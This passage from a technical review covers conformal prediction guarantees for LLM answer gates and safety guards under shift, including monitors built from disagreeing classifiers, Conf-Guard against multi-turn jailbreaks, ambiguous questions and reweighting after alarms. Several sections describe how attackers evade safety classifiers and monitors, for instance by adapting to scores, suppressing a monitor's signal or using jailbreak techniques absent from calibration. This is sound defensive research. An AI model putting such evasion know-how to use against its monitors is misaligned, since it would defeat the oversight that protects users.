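At 1,000 prompts a day, a 5% false-alarm rate means 50 false alarms, and using two second classifiers instead of one could double that. Leong also tried general language models with a simpler rule, which raises an alarm if the language model rates a prompt unsafe and DeBERTa rates it safe. GPT-4o-mini flagged 83.7% of the 49 prompts and raised seven false alarms on 1,000 harmless ones. When Leong translated the 49 prompts into Spanish, GPT-4o-mini flagged 63.3%.

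In another test, Leong compared two language models on 50 harmful prompts, and the comparison flagged only one (2%). Both models judged the content harmful, with average scores of about 0.8, so there was little disagreement to detect. No attack had got past the first model, so the low rate doesn't reflect missed attacks. But it does show that disagreement can't serve as a general detector of harmful content. There is also little disagreement to flag when both models wrongly rate a prompt as safe, which is much more dangerous. An attacker who knows about the monitor may also be able to suppress its signal.

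A second model helps only if the attack does not also affect it. Averaging four models did not protect Hu and Su's predictor, because all four read the same conversation and shifted in the same direction. The assistant's second model should therefore see the question without any text that an outsider could have added.

### Calibrating on attacked data

Another approach is to include attacks in the calibration set. If attacks during deployment resemble those in the set, exchangeability holds again. Hu and Su recalibrated their combined predictor on questions with unanimous wrong speakers, which restored coverage to 90.0% overall and to 83.9% in the second tenth. The average prediction set grew from 2.4 to 3.1 of the four options, so the answers became less informative. An operator would also have to know which questions are under attack, and could then decline to answer them instead.

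Qian and Xing (2025), in *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks*, studied image classifiers that face a stronger or weaker attack at test time than in the calibration set. An attack's strength is the largest change it makes to any pixel. If the strengths match, the usual guarantee holds. A stronger attack at test time lowers coverage, and a weaker one raises it by making the prediction sets larger than necessary.

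Qian and Xing accept coverage within a tolerance band, such as 88% to 92% for a target of 90%, and derive the range of attack strengths for which coverage stays within it. The range is wider if the tolerance is wider, and narrower if small changes to an image have a large effect on the classifier's probabilities. Calibrating on a stronger attack shifts the range towards stronger attacks. The width of the range stays the same under their theorem, but it grew in their experiments. The theorem relies on an approximation for weak attacks, so an operator should measure the range instead of calculating it.

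A monitor would need to check the assumption that attacks stay within this range. This is difficult even for images, because the defender doesn't know an attack's strength. Text also has no obvious equivalent of a pixel change, so the method would be hard to transfer to the assistant.

Li (2026), in *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance*, assumes a known attack mechanism instead of a known strength. A language model sorts network traffic into five categories, and an attacker can alter some features of that traffic, such as the number of packets sent. Li applied random changes to these features in the calibration data and tested on traffic with changes from the same distribution. The target was 95% coverage:

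| Dataset | Coverage after calibration on clean traffic | Coverage after calibration on altered traffic |
|---|---|---|
| HIKARI-2021 | 84.9% | 94.6% |
| CIC-IDS-2018 | 39.0% | 95.0% |
| RT-IoT2022 | 9.0% | 96.7% |

The sets for HIKARI-2021 usually contained a single category, but those for CIC-IDS-2018 contained an average of 4.2 of the five categories. A set that large satisfies the guarantee but gives an analyst almost no information.

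The operator has to check that attackers alter traffic at random, in the way the calibration assumed. When Li simulated an attacker who adapts to the model's scores, coverage on CIC-IDS-2018 fell to about 87% for one model and to between 76% and 79% for another. Coverage falls by at most the total-variation distance between the scores in calibration and in use, as in the simpler bound that Barber and colleagues mention. The operator can infer from an observed coverage of 76%, against a target of 95%, that this distance was at least 0.19, but only after the fact.

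Li's other solution is to remove every feature that an attacker can change, along with every feature computed from one. The attack then can't alter the score, so the guarantee holds however much the attacker knows. In 180 attempts on RT-IoT2022, no attack changed the model's input. With the full set of features, the same kind of attack had reduced coverage to less than 1%. Removing the features lowered accuracy on clean traffic by 7 to 14 points. The guarantee depends on a complete list of the features an attacker can affect. When Li removed only the features that attackers control directly and kept those computed from them, coverage fell by 0.5 to 1 point under attack.

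The assistant's gate could use the same idea by scoring each question without other speakers' messages or retrieved documents. Those texts then could not affect the score, but the assistant would lose any useful information they contain. The user still writes the question, so this would not protect against an attack in the question itself.

### Conf-Guard and attacks that unfold over a conversation

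Some jailbreaks take several turns, and each message may look harmless by itself. *Conf-Guard* (Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem, 2026) describes a guard that computes a safety score at every turn and ends the conversation when the score falls to a threshold. The guard is guaranteed, with probability at least γ, to stop a malicious conversation before the user sees an unsafe response.

The calibration set consists of n malicious conversations, each with a label for the turn at which the model first gives an unsafe response. The method picks the least strict threshold that stops enough of them in time:

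conversations stopped in time ≥ γ × (n + 1)

For γ = 90% and 416 conversations, the guard must stop at least 376 in time. With 15 conversations, it must stop all of them, and with fewer than nine, it can meet the guarantee only by refusing every conversation from the start.

The theorem requires whole conversations to be exchangeable, but not the turns within them. The guarantee therefore still holds if an attacker changes tactics from one message to the next, as long as the calibration attackers did so in the same way. Zhang and colleagues suggest hiring randomly selected teams of testers to produce the calibration conversations.

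Tests found no violation of the guarantee in 78 combinations of dataset, classifier and setting. However, the guarantee does not cover how many harmless conversations the guard ends. With the threshold set so that the guard ended 5% of harmless conversations, the best versions let through 3% to 13% of the attacks written by a language model, but 20% and 47% of those in two datasets based on human attackers. An operator who wants to stop 90% of human attacks would therefore have to end many more harmless conversations.

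To test the guarantee when its assumption doesn't hold, Zhang and colleagues calibrated the guard on ten attack strategies and tested it on three others. The guarantee held in most cases but failed in some, such as when LlamaPromptGuard-2 was the underlying classifier. The researchers name the constant development of new jailbreak techniques as a main limitation.

The guarantee also applies to one conversation at a time. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success and attempts are independent, an attacker who makes seven attempts has a 52% chance of succeeding at least once. But after the guard ends a conversation, the attacker will probably try something different, which makes the next attempt less like the calibration data. The operator should therefore count repeated attempts by the same user.

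The operator needs to monitor whether current attacks resemble those in the calibration set. Conversations the guard has stopped are poor evidence of this, because they exclude the attacks it missed. The operator can instead ask testers to try each new technique in, say, 50 conversations. A guard that stops 90% of such attacks would miss ten or more of the 50 only about 2% of the time, so ten or more misses are a strong sign that the guarantee does not cover the new technique.

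## Recognising ambiguous queries

A question can mislead the gate without any attacker or change in traffic, simply because its wording doesn't settle which answers are right. Here is one question in three versions:

| Version | Question | Right answer | Best response if the sampled answers vary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-answer | Which city is the seat of South Africa's parliament? | Cape Town | Look it up or decline |
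| Multi-answer | Name one of South Africa's capital cities. | Pretoria, Cape Town or Bloemfontein | Return any of the three |
| Unclear | Which city is the seat of that country's parliament? | None until the user names the country | Ask which country |

If a model's answers to the single-answer version of a question vary, the model lacks knowledge. Varied answers to the multi-answer version may all be right. The unclear version has no settled meaning, so getting the same answer ten times is no reason to trust it. Researchers call both multi-answer and unclear questions "ambiguous", although the two affect uncertainty scores differently.

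### How ambiguity undermines the guarantee

The alignment criterion scores every answer against the reading of the question used in the reference. Suppose the assistant answers 1,000 questions a day and 80 of its answers are wrong by this criterion. Suppose also that 100 of the questions have two equally common readings, and the assistant always answers the one used in the reference. Half of the people who ask those 100 questions meant the other reading. If 8 of the 100 answers were already wrong by the criterion, about 46 of the remaining 92 are wrong for the person who asked. Users then experience an error rate of about 12.6%, while the measured rate stays at 8%.

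Calibration sets often leave out ambiguous questions. Quiz writers try to give each question one answer, but people who look something up take less care. The AmbigQA dataset contains naturally occurring questions. *Localizing Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models via Shapley Values* (2026) explains that the dataset gives each ambiguous question several rewritten versions, one per reading, with an answer to each. Its creators found ambiguity in more than half of natural queries, according to Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026) in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*. An operator who calibrates on quiz questions and then serves ordinary users therefore loses exchangeability from the start. Deleting disputed questions from the calibration set has the same effect.

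### When experts disagree about the right answer

Stutz, Roy and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth*, studied photographs of skin conditions whose diagnosis dermatologists often disagreed on. Each dermatologist ranked the plausible diagnoses from 419 possible conditions. The usual practice is to combine the rankings and keep only the top condition as the label. With these labels and a target of 73%, the prediction sets contained the top condition about 73% of the time, but they captured only 62% of the total weight that the dermatologists' rankings gave to the conditions.

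Suppose a user asks an assistant "What is the capital of South Africa?" Of ten raters who answer the same question, six say Pretoria, three Cape Town and one Bloemfontein. If a majority vote decides the only right answer, a prediction set that contains only Pretoria counts as a full success, although four of the ten raters gave a different answer.

Stutz and colleagues' remedy, Monte Carlo conformal prediction, keeps the disagreement:

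1. Turn the raters' answers to each calibration question into weights, here 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.
2. Draw m labels at random according to these weights.
3. Compute a score for every drawn label, and set the threshold from all the scores together.

With one label per question, the standard guarantee holds, but the threshold depends on which labels are drawn. Using ten labels per question reduces this variation. However, ten copies of one question are not exchangeable with a single new question, so the proof guarantees coverage of only 1 − 2α, or 46% for a target of 73%. In the experiments, average coverage stayed close to the target. Stutz and colleagues also give a version that almost restores the full guarantee by using part of the calibration data for a correction. *E-Values Expand the Scope of Conformal Prediction* reaches 1 − α with all m labels by replacing p-values with e-values, which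 average at most 1 under the null hypothesis.

The honest sets were larger, averaging 4.57 skin conditions instead of 2.66. The guarantee also applies only to the experts' opinions, because nobody recorded the true diagnoses.

The gate can use a simple form of this idea if, for each calibration answer, the operator picks one rater at random and records whether that rater accepts it. Each record is still either right or wrong, so the Clopper-Pearson bound still applies. "At most 10% wrong" then means that a randomly chosen rater would reject at most 10% of the returned answers. This works for disputed answers, but it doesn't help with a question about "that country", which raters could answer only by guessing.

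### A test with matched questions

Goloburda and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, measured how the type of question affects uncertainty scores. They took 592 questions with several valid answers and had GPT-5 write a single-answer, a multi-answer and an unclear version of each. Human annotators checked every version. The unclear ones were the hardest to produce, and the annotators edited 218 of them, often because GPT-5 had removed too much or too little context. After rejections, 539 matched triplets remained.

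Five models answered all the questions: Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-12B, Qwen-2.5-14B, Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4.1. Goloburda and colleagues then compared 16 uncertainty methods by their prediction rejection ratio. This ratio is calculated by removing up to 75% of the answers step by step, starting with the most uncertain, and tracking the accuracy of the rest. A ratio of 0 means the method does no better than removing answers at random, and 1 means it removes all the wrong answers first. For unclear questions, only a request for clarification or a refusal counted as right.

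| Method (average over five models) | Single-answer | Multi-answer | Single-answer and unclear | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 | 0.425 |
| Verbalised confidence | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 | 0.319 |
| Semantic density | 0.644 | 0.392 | 0.427 | 0.379 |

For verbalised confidence, the model reads its own answer and outputs a probability that the answer is right. Semantic density measures how much of the probability falls on answers close in meaning to the main one. Averaged across models, all 16 methods did worse whenever the test included questions that were unclear or had more than one answer.

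The two kinds of question shift the scores in opposite directions. Having several valid answers inflates uncertainty. If a model spreads its probability evenly over N right answers, the entropy is ln N, or 1.10 for a question about a country with three capitals. A gate with an entropy threshold of 0.8 would decline that question even if all ten sampled answers were right.

When a question was ambiguous, the models usually picked one reading and repeated the same answer, so their uncertainty scores were lower than for wrong answers to clear questions. A gate that accepts answers with low scores lets these through. Of 2,695 responses to ambiguous questions, 23 asked for clarification or declined to answer. Llama-3.1-8B did so for 3.5% of the questions, Qwen for 0.7% and the other three models for none. Goloburda and colleagues describe these responses as uninstructed, but they prompted the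 models to provide only the answer in one sentence, which probably discouraged requests for clarification. An assistant with a different prompt may ask more often.

The averages also hide large differences between models. On multi-answer questions, semantic entropy fell from 0.743 to 0.237 for Llama-3.3-70B but rose from 0.611 to 0.640 for Llama-3.1-8B. Goloburda and colleagues suggest that a small model may have learned only one of the valid answers and repeat it, while a larger one has learned several and alternates between them. If so, the inflation could grow when the operator moves to a better model.

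Verbalised confidence varied even more. For GPT-4.1, it had the best ratio of any method on single-answer questions (0.855), but this fell to 0.305 when unclear questions were added. For Qwen it fell only from 0.572 to 0.528, and for the newer GPT-5.4 from 0.625 to 0.577. So some models can report doubts about an unclear question even when their sampled answers agree, but the operator has to test whether the model in use does.

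The earlier study *MAQA* (2024) fits this pattern. Its multi-answer questions reduced the accuracy of uncertainty scores much more than AmbigQA's ambiguous questions did. *MAQA* attributes the difference to the form of AmbigQA's questions, most of which seem to ask for one answer.

### Why a single score can't separate the cases

Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, give a theoretical account of the problem with multi-answer questions. They compare the model's distribution of answers, p, with a true distribution, p\*, which gives each valid answer its proper share:

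total uncertainty = H(p\*) + KL(p\* ‖ p)

H(p\*) is the entropy of the true distribution, which no model can reduce. The Kullback-Leibler divergence (KL) measures how far the model's distribution is from the true one, and is the part that reflects the model's own error.

If a question has one right answer, H(p\*) is 0 and the model's error is −ln p(right answer). High entropy then means a large error. For example, if the samples spread evenly over ten cities, the right city has a probability of at most 0.1, so the error is at least 2.30. If the model is accurate on average, low entropy makes a small error likely, though the model still makes some confident mistakes.

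When a query has several right answers, the model's distribution alone no longer determines its error. Suppose the model gives Pretoria, Cape Town and Bloemfontein a probability of one third each. If all three are equally valid, the model's error is 0. If only Cape Town is right, the error is ln 3, or 1.10. Any formula that uses only the model's distribution gives the same result in both cases.

To test this, Tomov and colleagues estimated the true answer distributions for 468 questions from MAQA and 2,553 from AmbigQA by counting how often Wikipedia states each fact. They measured how often a score correctly ranked two questions by the size of the model's error, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. Semantic entropy ranked 73% to 91% of pairs correctly on TriviaQA, 52% to 59% on MAQA and 57% to 67% on AmbigQA. A score based on disagreement between three models fell from at least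 85% on TriviaQA to about 50% on MAQA.

These near-random results overstate the problem for the assistant's operator. A model that always names Elsa when asked for a princess in *Frozen* has a large error by this measure because Wikipedia also mentions Anna, but Elsa is a correct answer for the assistant to give. When Goloburda and colleagues counted any valid answer as right, semantic entropy still had a ratio of 0.429. Tomov and colleagues also restrict their analysis to ambiguity that clarification can't resolve, so their theory doesn't explain why unclear questions get low scores.

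Better grouping of the answers removes some of the spread. Suppose five samples say "in the 1920s" and five say "1926". Semantic entropy treats these as two different answers and gives 0.69, although 1926 implies the 1920s. *Beyond Semantic Equivalence* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) moves the probability of a general answer to the more specific answers that imply it, which reduces the entropy here to 0. The resulting score detected wrong answers better than semantic entropy, by up to 7.1 points of AUROC. The method addresses compatible answers that differ in precision, and the paper sets ambiguous queries aside.

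### Adding an ambiguity signal to error prediction

Staliūnaitė and colleagues train a small network to estimate the probability â that a question is ambiguous. Two other networks predict errors, one for clear questions and one for ambiguous ones, and the method mixes their predictions:

error score = (1 − â) × prediction for clear questions + â × prediction for ambiguous questions

High entropy can then count strongly against an answer to a clear question and only weakly against one to an ambiguous question. The table gives the prediction rejection ratio for the model Qwen3-14B:

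| Error predictor | AmbigQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.421 | 0.641 |
| Semantic entropy and predicted ambiguity | 0.513 | 0.759 |
| Semantic entropy and the dataset's ambiguity labels | 0.471 | 0.673 |
| Six uncertainty scores | 0.555 | 0.787 |
| Six scores and predicted ambiguity | 0.571 | 0.795 |
| Six scores and the dataset's ambiguity labels | 0.575 | 0.788 |

For semantic entropy, the network's imperfect ambiguity predictions improved error prediction more than the ambiguity labels themselves did. Staliūnaitė and colleagues think this is because a probability carries more information than a yes-or-no label. Another likely reason is that the network uses other uncertainty scores as inputs, so its predictions also contain information from those scores. When all six scores were already in use, the gain was at most 0.02 in this table, so recognising ambiguity itself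 seems to add little to error prediction.

The method needs training questions with ambiguity labels. For these two datasets, Staliūnaitė and colleagues also chose their settings on the same data they used to report results, so the results may be somewhat optimistic. The bigger limitation for the assistant is that the evaluation accepts an answer to any valid reading of the question. A better ratio means fewer false answers, but the user may still get an answer that is true only for a reading they didn't intend.

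### Disagreement as a reason to ask

Yang, Zhao and Dou (2026), in *CLAIM*, train a model to decide when to ask a clarifying question. They collect answers to each training query from several different language models and compute the semantic entropy of those answers. An entropy of 0.45 or more suggests that the query needs clarification. With five models and natural logarithms, one differing answer is enough to reach this threshold, because a four-to-one split gives an entropy of 0.50.

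Disagreement between models is an unreliable sign of ambiguity on its own, so another model reads the query and judges whether essential information is missing. If the two signals conflict, a further model decides. The extra checks are sensible because models also disagree about obscure facts, where clarification from the user would not help, and can agree on one reading of an unclear question.

The method then generates several clarifying questions and simulates the user's reply to each. It keeps the question that reduces the entropy most:

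information gain = entropy before the reply − entropy after the reply

When asked "What is the capital of South Africa?", the models might split evenly between three cities, with an entropy of 1.10. If the user then answers the clarifying question "Do you mean the seat of government, parliament or the highest court?", the models might all agree, which would reduce the entropy to 0, a gain of 1.10. Asking about the user's travel plans instead would not reduce the entropy.

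All of this happens offline. Yang and colleagues use the resulting examples to train a single model that needs one call per query. They report that it learned stable clarification behaviour that generalised, without any human labels. But because models judged the examples instead of people, the trained model can inherit those models' mistakes.

### Limiting the guarantee to matchable questions

Azizi (2026), in *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation*, calls a free-form question matchable if the reference answer is among the model's sampled answers. Coverage cannot exceed the share of matchable questions, the same limit that SConU expresses as a minimum risk level. Azizi contributes a method that predicts from the question alone, before sampling, whether it will be matchable, and calibrates a separate threshold for the questions predicted to be matchable.

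If ρ is the share of passed questions that are not matchable after all, then for those that pass

1 − α − ρ ≤ coverage ≤ 1 − ρ

With a target of 90% and ρ = 15%, coverage lies between 75% and 85%. No threshold can raise it above 85%, so the operator would need a better predictor or more samples to reach the target. Across 30 combinations of models and datasets, average coverage was 65% for all questions and 74% for those that passed. That is still far short of 90%, and the excluded questions have no guarantee.

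Matchable does not mean clear. If the samples for the capital of South Africa include all three cities, the question is matchable whichever reading the reference assumes. To measure ambiguity, Azizi uses an idea from *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling* (2023). The model writes several clarified versions of the question and answers each one several times. Then

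ambiguity = entropy of all the answers together − average entropy within each version

If three versions of the question each produce a different city, and the answers within each version agree, the total is 1.10, the average within versions is 0 and the ambiguity is 1.10. If every version produces the same even mix of cities, the ambiguity is 0, which points to a knowledge gap. A question with several correct answers, such as "Name one of South Africa's capital cities", also produces a mix within every version, so this calculation would misclassify it as a knowledge gap. The result also depends on whether the model can generate the reading the user intended.

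| Remedy | Reported result | Main costs |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity signal (Staliūnaitė and colleagues) | Ratio up from 0.421 to 0.513 with semantic entropy, but only from 0.555 to 0.571 with six scores | Ambiguity labels for training |
| Trained clarification (Yang and colleagues) | One model learns when to ask, without human labels | Many model calls offline; users have to reply |
| Matchable questions only (Azizi) | Coverage of 74%, compared with 65% for all questions | Many samples per question; no guarantee for the rest |

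Only Azizi's method has a coverage guarantee, and only the trained clarifier determines what the user meant. The assistant can combine clarification with a restricted guarantee.

### A procedure for the assistant

1. Have a model write up to five plausible readings of the question, and ask a second model whether essential information is missing.
2. Answer each reading several times, and compute the entropy within and between readings.
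3. If the readings lead to the same answer and nothing essential is missing, send the original question to the gate as usual.
4. If two or three readings lead to different answers and each answer passes the gate, return them all and state which reading each belongs to. For the capital of South Africa, this is more helpful than a question.
5. If there are more readings, or the question refers to something unknown such as "that country", ask the clarifying question that would separate the readings best.
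6. If the question asks for any one example, have the model list all valid answers several times. If the lists agree, the variation is probably harmless. None of these studies tested this step.
7. Log the readings, the action taken and whether the guarantee covers the answer.

With five readings and ten answers for each, this takes 50 answers per question instead of ten. To reduce this number, the operator can run the second model's check on every question and generate readings only for those it flags, but this misses ambiguous questions that the check wrongly passes.

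The operator should run the calibration questions through steps 1 to 3 and set the threshold using those that pass. The guarantee covers answers to rewritten readings only if the calibration set includes such rewrites. Even then, if three answers each have a 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong can be as high as 30%. Answers given after a clarifying exchange also need their own calibration examples.

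### Errors of the ambiguity detector

Ambiguity is hard to detect. Staliūnaitė and colleagues' network achieved an AUROC of 69% to 73% on AmbigQA and about 62% on TriviaQA. Suppose, as in the earlier example, 100 of the 1,000 questions that would pass the gate each day are unclear, and the detector has an AUROC of 73%. If its scores are roughly normal and it flags 20% of the clear questions, it catches about 51 of the unclear ones. The assistant then asks about 231 clarifying questions a day, 180 of them unnecessary.

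The 49 unclear queries that the detector misses are more harmful. Of the 769 answers that the assistant returns without asking, about 84 (10.9%) are wrong for the person who asked. This error rate is lower than the 12.6% without a detector, but still above the 10% limit. To meet the limit with the same number of unnecessary clarifying questions, the detector would have to catch 68 of the 100 unclear queries.

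The labels used to train and test a detector can be wrong too. Staliūnaitė and colleagues state that about 16% of TriviaQA's questions are ambiguous, but their accuracy figures for ambiguous, clear and all questions imply that their labels marked nearly half as ambiguous. A language model produced those labels, while people produced AmbigQA's, which may be one reason detection works better on AmbigQA.

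The operator can get more relevant labels from the assistant's own traffic. Two people independently write down how they interpret each question in a random sample, without seeing the assistant's answer. If their interpretations differ, the question counts as unclear. The sample should include questions that the detector passed, because only those can show what it missed. If both people make an assumption that the user did not, they will miss the ambiguity too, so the assistant can also ask some users whether it understood their question correctly.

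## What to do after an alarm

An alarm gives the operator reason to doubt the 10% limit, but it rarely identifies the cause. The operator can protect users immediately by suspending the guarantee and passing doubtful questions to people. The next step is to find the cause, because fixing the wrong one can leave the error rate unchanged.

Suspending the guarantee means no longer telling users that at most 10% of the answers are wrong. The suspension also has to cover answers returned before the alarm, since the shift began earlier. If the error rate rises to 15% and the operator labels 50 answers a day, a betting test on the error rate typically takes five days to raise the alarm. By then the assistant has returned about 5,000 answers, 750 of them wrong, and someone may need to recheck the most important of the 5,000.

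The safest way to protect users is to decline every question. If staff then spend five minutes on each, 1,000 questions a day take 83 hours, the work of about ten full-time employees. Declining only the hospital's 50 questions takes about four hours of staff time, but the operator must be able to recognise them and be fairly sure that the other questions are unaffected. A stricter threshold can increase errors, as in the earlier hospital example, where it raised the error rate from 15.4% to 29%.

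The repair depends on what the logs, the monitors and a random sample of fresh labels reveal:

| Finding | Repair | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| The inputs changed, but the error rate is within the limit | Keep the gate and recalibrate the monitor | Labels; a less sensitive monitor |
| A different mix of familiar questions | Reweight the calibration questions, or set a threshold for each topic | More refusals |
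| A kind of question that the calibration set lacks | Pass these questions to people, label some and calibrate on them | Staff time until there are enough labels |
| Right answers that have changed | Update the model or its documents, and mark the affected calibration answers again | Expert labels |
| A new model version, prompt or set of documents | Roll back, or rerun the calibration questions and mark the new answers | Computation and marking |
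| A judge model that has become unreliable | Calibrate it again on human marks | Human marks |
| An attack | Block its route, for example by scoring questions without outsiders' text | Lost context |
| Unclear questions | Ask the user what they meant | An extra exchange |

When the model changes, the operator can keep the calibration questions and reference answers, but has to generate new answers and mark them, because the new model's answers differ from the old model's. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) examines filters that remove doubtful claims from a model's answers. When the answers came from Qwen3-4B but the calibration claims came from GPT-4, the share of fully correct answers could fall below the target, especially if the target was high.

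### Reweighting the calibration questions

If only the mix of questions has changed, the operator can reweight the calibration questions, as *WATCH* does. The underlying method is weighted conformal prediction, which Tibshirani and colleagues introduced in 2019. Its weights are density ratios:

w(x) = how common question x is in new traffic / how common it was during calibration

For a new question, the threshold is the smallest score q for which

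total weight of calibration questions with a score of at most q ≥ (1 − α) × (total weight of all calibration questions + weight of the new question)

With every weight equal to 1, this is ordinary conformal prediction.

Suppose there are 500 calibration questions, 50 of them about drug doses. At the old threshold, the prediction sets miss the right answer for 20 of the dose questions and 30 of the others, or 10% overall. Dose questions then rise from 10% to 20% of the traffic, so the weights are again 2 for a dose question and 0.89 for any other. The weighted misses total 20 × 2 + 30 × 0.89 = 66.7 out of 500, or 13.3%, which is also the miss rate on the new traffic. The method therefore raises the threshold until the weighted miss rate is about 10%.

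Coverage is then at least 90% on average over the new traffic if the weights are correct, the right answers haven't changed, and the calibration data includes every kind of new question. The last two conditions correspond to the limits described for *WATCH*.

Even correct weights can produce useless prediction sets. If the calibration weights add up to 500 and the new question has a weight of 60, that question makes up more than 10% of the total. No finite threshold then satisfies the formula, so the set contains every possible answer.

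The formula applies to prediction sets but not to the gate's Clopper-Pearson bound, which counts whole errors. For the gate, the operator can thin the calibration set. In the example, they keep all 50 dose questions and keep each of the other questions with a probability of 0.89/2, or 44%. This discards about half of the labels and leaves about 250 questions, 20% of them about doses. The usual bound applies to the remaining questions.

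### When estimated weights correct nothing

In practice the weights usually come from a classifier that tells new questions from calibration questions, as in *WATCH*. If it gives a question a probability p of being new, then

w(x) = p / (1 − p) × (number of calibration questions / number of new questions)

With 300 calibration questions, 200 new ones and p = 0.6, the weight is 2.25.

Weighting the calibration data with a classifier works badly if the classifier separates the calibration data from the new data too well. *KMM-CP* (2026) notes that these weights can vary wildly when the two groups barely overlap. It instead uses kernel mean matching, which chooses the weights directly so that the average kernel features of the weighted calibration data match those of the new data.

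Leong found an extreme case with the four safety classifiers from the window-test benchmark. After an alarm, the software estimated weights from each classifier's embeddings of 300 calibration prompts and a sample of new ones, and limited every weight to between 0.1 and 10. The aim was 90% coverage without new labels. For three of the four classifiers, practically all the weights ended up at the lower limit of 0.1, under every shift tested:

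| Classifier and shift | Coverage without weights | Coverage with weights | Effective sample size (of 300) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa, paraphrases | 39.5% | 78.5% | 46 |
| DeBERTa, jailbreaks | 82.5% | 98.5% | 88 |
| DeBERTa, optimised suffixes | 58.5% | 60.5% | 206 |
| Text-Moderation, paraphrases | 36.5% | 37.0% | 300 |
| Llama Guard 3, paraphrases | 17.5% | 19.0% | 300 |
| ShieldGemma, paraphrases | 19.0% | 19.5% | 300 |

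The last column shows why an operator could miss this failure. The effective sample size measures how evenly the weights are spread:

effective sample size = (Σ w)² / Σ w²

A low effective sample size is a familiar warning sign because it means that a few calibration examples determine the threshold. Equal weights give the highest possible value, but they leave the mix of calibration examples unchanged. For example, 300 weights of 0.1 give 30²/3 = 300, the same as 300 weights of 1. In this table, the highest values occur with the smallest repairs.

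Some of the small gains are also an artefact of Leong's code, which gives the new prompt a fixed weight of 1. That weight counts for more when the other 300 prompts have a total weight of only 30. This raises the threshold from the 90.3rd percentile of the calibration scores to the 93.0th, whatever the new prompts look like.

The cause is that a classifier trained on only a few hundred prompts can separate almost any two groups when the embeddings have this many dimensions (768 for Text-Moderation and more than 3,500 for the two large models). Leong confirmed this for Text-Moderation by splitting unshifted prompts at random into two groups. The classifier sorted 94% of its training prompts correctly but did little better than guessing on prompts it had not seen, and 30% of the weights still fell to the lower limit.

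Leong then reduced the embeddings to 32 dimensions with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which they vary most. On the jailbreak shift, coverage rose from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard and from 69.0% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma. The 69.0% seems to be ShieldGemma's coverage without weights. The faulty weights had already raised it to 76.5%, so reducing the dimensions probably added about 13 points. With 64 dimensions, ShieldGemma's weights all fell to the lower limit again, and with 128 dimensions both models' weights did.

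These results are promising, but an operator shouldn't rely on them yet. Leong did not repeat the coverage test on the other shifts. The calibration prompts were all harmless and the new ones all harmful, so the correct label changed along with the inputs. Leong also did not measure the size of the prediction sets. With only two labels, a set that contains both is always correct, so some of the extra coverage may come from prompts on which the classifier in effect abstains.

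An operator who uses estimated weights should check how many of them are at a limit, and how well the classifier tells new questions from old ones when it hasn't trained on them. If it separates them almost perfectly, the new questions hardly overlap with the old ones and reweighting can't help. If it does no better than guessing, the weights mostly reflect noise.

### Three repairs for language models

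In *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) estimate the weights from embeddings of the calibration questions and a batch of unlabelled new ones. To avoid prediction sets that contain every answer, they replace each new question's weight with the largest calibration weight, which also lets them use one threshold for the whole batch.

Reweighted conformal prediction was tested on multiple-choice questions from 17 subjects of the MMLU benchmark, with calibration on one subject and testing on another, for all 272 ordered pairs and 16 open models. For every model, ordinary conformal prediction fell well short of the 90% coverage target on some pairs, and for several models it did so on more than half. Reweighting raised the median coverage for every model and helped most where the shortfall was largest, while the prediction sets grew only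 modestly.

The coverage bound for this method subtracts a term that depends on how much the scores of new questions differ from those of the calibration questions. The operator can't calculate this term without labels. Lin and colleagues also write that the method becomes more cautious when all the calibration weights are low, but with their default setting this is true only if the weights are uneven. If every weight is 0.1, the largest is also 0.1, so the common factor cancels out and the result is ordinary conformal prediction. The failure that Leong found would therefore go unnoticed here too.

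Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoFact*, update the weights continuously as unlabelled questions arrive. Several estimators, each trained on a different stretch of recent traffic, contribute to the weights in proportion to how well they have done. The method removes doubtful claims from long answers so that at most 10% of the answers still contain a false one. The next table compares it with ordinary conformal prediction and with the method by Cherian and colleagues that gives guarantees for groups. The mix of questions changed in four artificial patterns over 2,000 steps:

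| Method | Medical answers without false claims | Claims kept | Biographies without false claims | Claims kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conformal prediction | 81–83% | 91% | 88% | 78% |
| Guarantees for groups | 94–95% | 36–40% | 72–73% | 91% |
| CoFact | 89–90% | 71–72% | 90% | 75% |

CoFact came closest to the target on both datasets. On the medical answers, it did so by deleting about 20 percentage points more of the claims than the ordinary method. On real user prompts in chronological order, it fell short for the first 50 steps and came close to 90% only after step 150 of roughly 350.

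Hu and colleagues prove that the average rate of answers with false claims approaches the target as the stream and the calibration set grow, but more slowly if the traffic changes a lot. The proof assumes that the truth of a given answer doesn't change, that the calibration data cover all new questions, and that the estimated weights don't shrink towards zero on the calibration data. Leong's results suggest that the last condition, which Hu and colleagues call mild, can fail easily with high-dimensional embeddings.

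*Robust Uncertainty Quantification for Self-Evolving Large Language Models via Continual Domain Pretraining* (Zhou and Cheng, 2026) covers a model that developers retrain on one subject after another. The method estimates only how common each known subject is in the new traffic. It assigns each question to the subject with the most similar embeddings, then corrects for errors in this sorting. Suppose the software recognises 90% of medical questions and mislabels 5% of the others as medical. If it labels 220 of 1,000 new questions as medical, the true number of medical questions, m, satisfies 0.90m + 0.05(1,000 − m) = 220, so m is 200. The operator then reweights or resamples the calibration questions to match the estimated mix of subjects.

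On trivia questions, these estimates were off by 1% to 11% for each subject. Coverage stayed close to the target whether an easy or a hard subject dominated, while the uncorrected method had too much coverage in one case and too little in the other. The corrected method also refuses to answer questions on which the model's samples disagree strongly. For Llama-3.1-8B, sets averaged 3.4 answers at a target of 90% and 8.0 at 95%.

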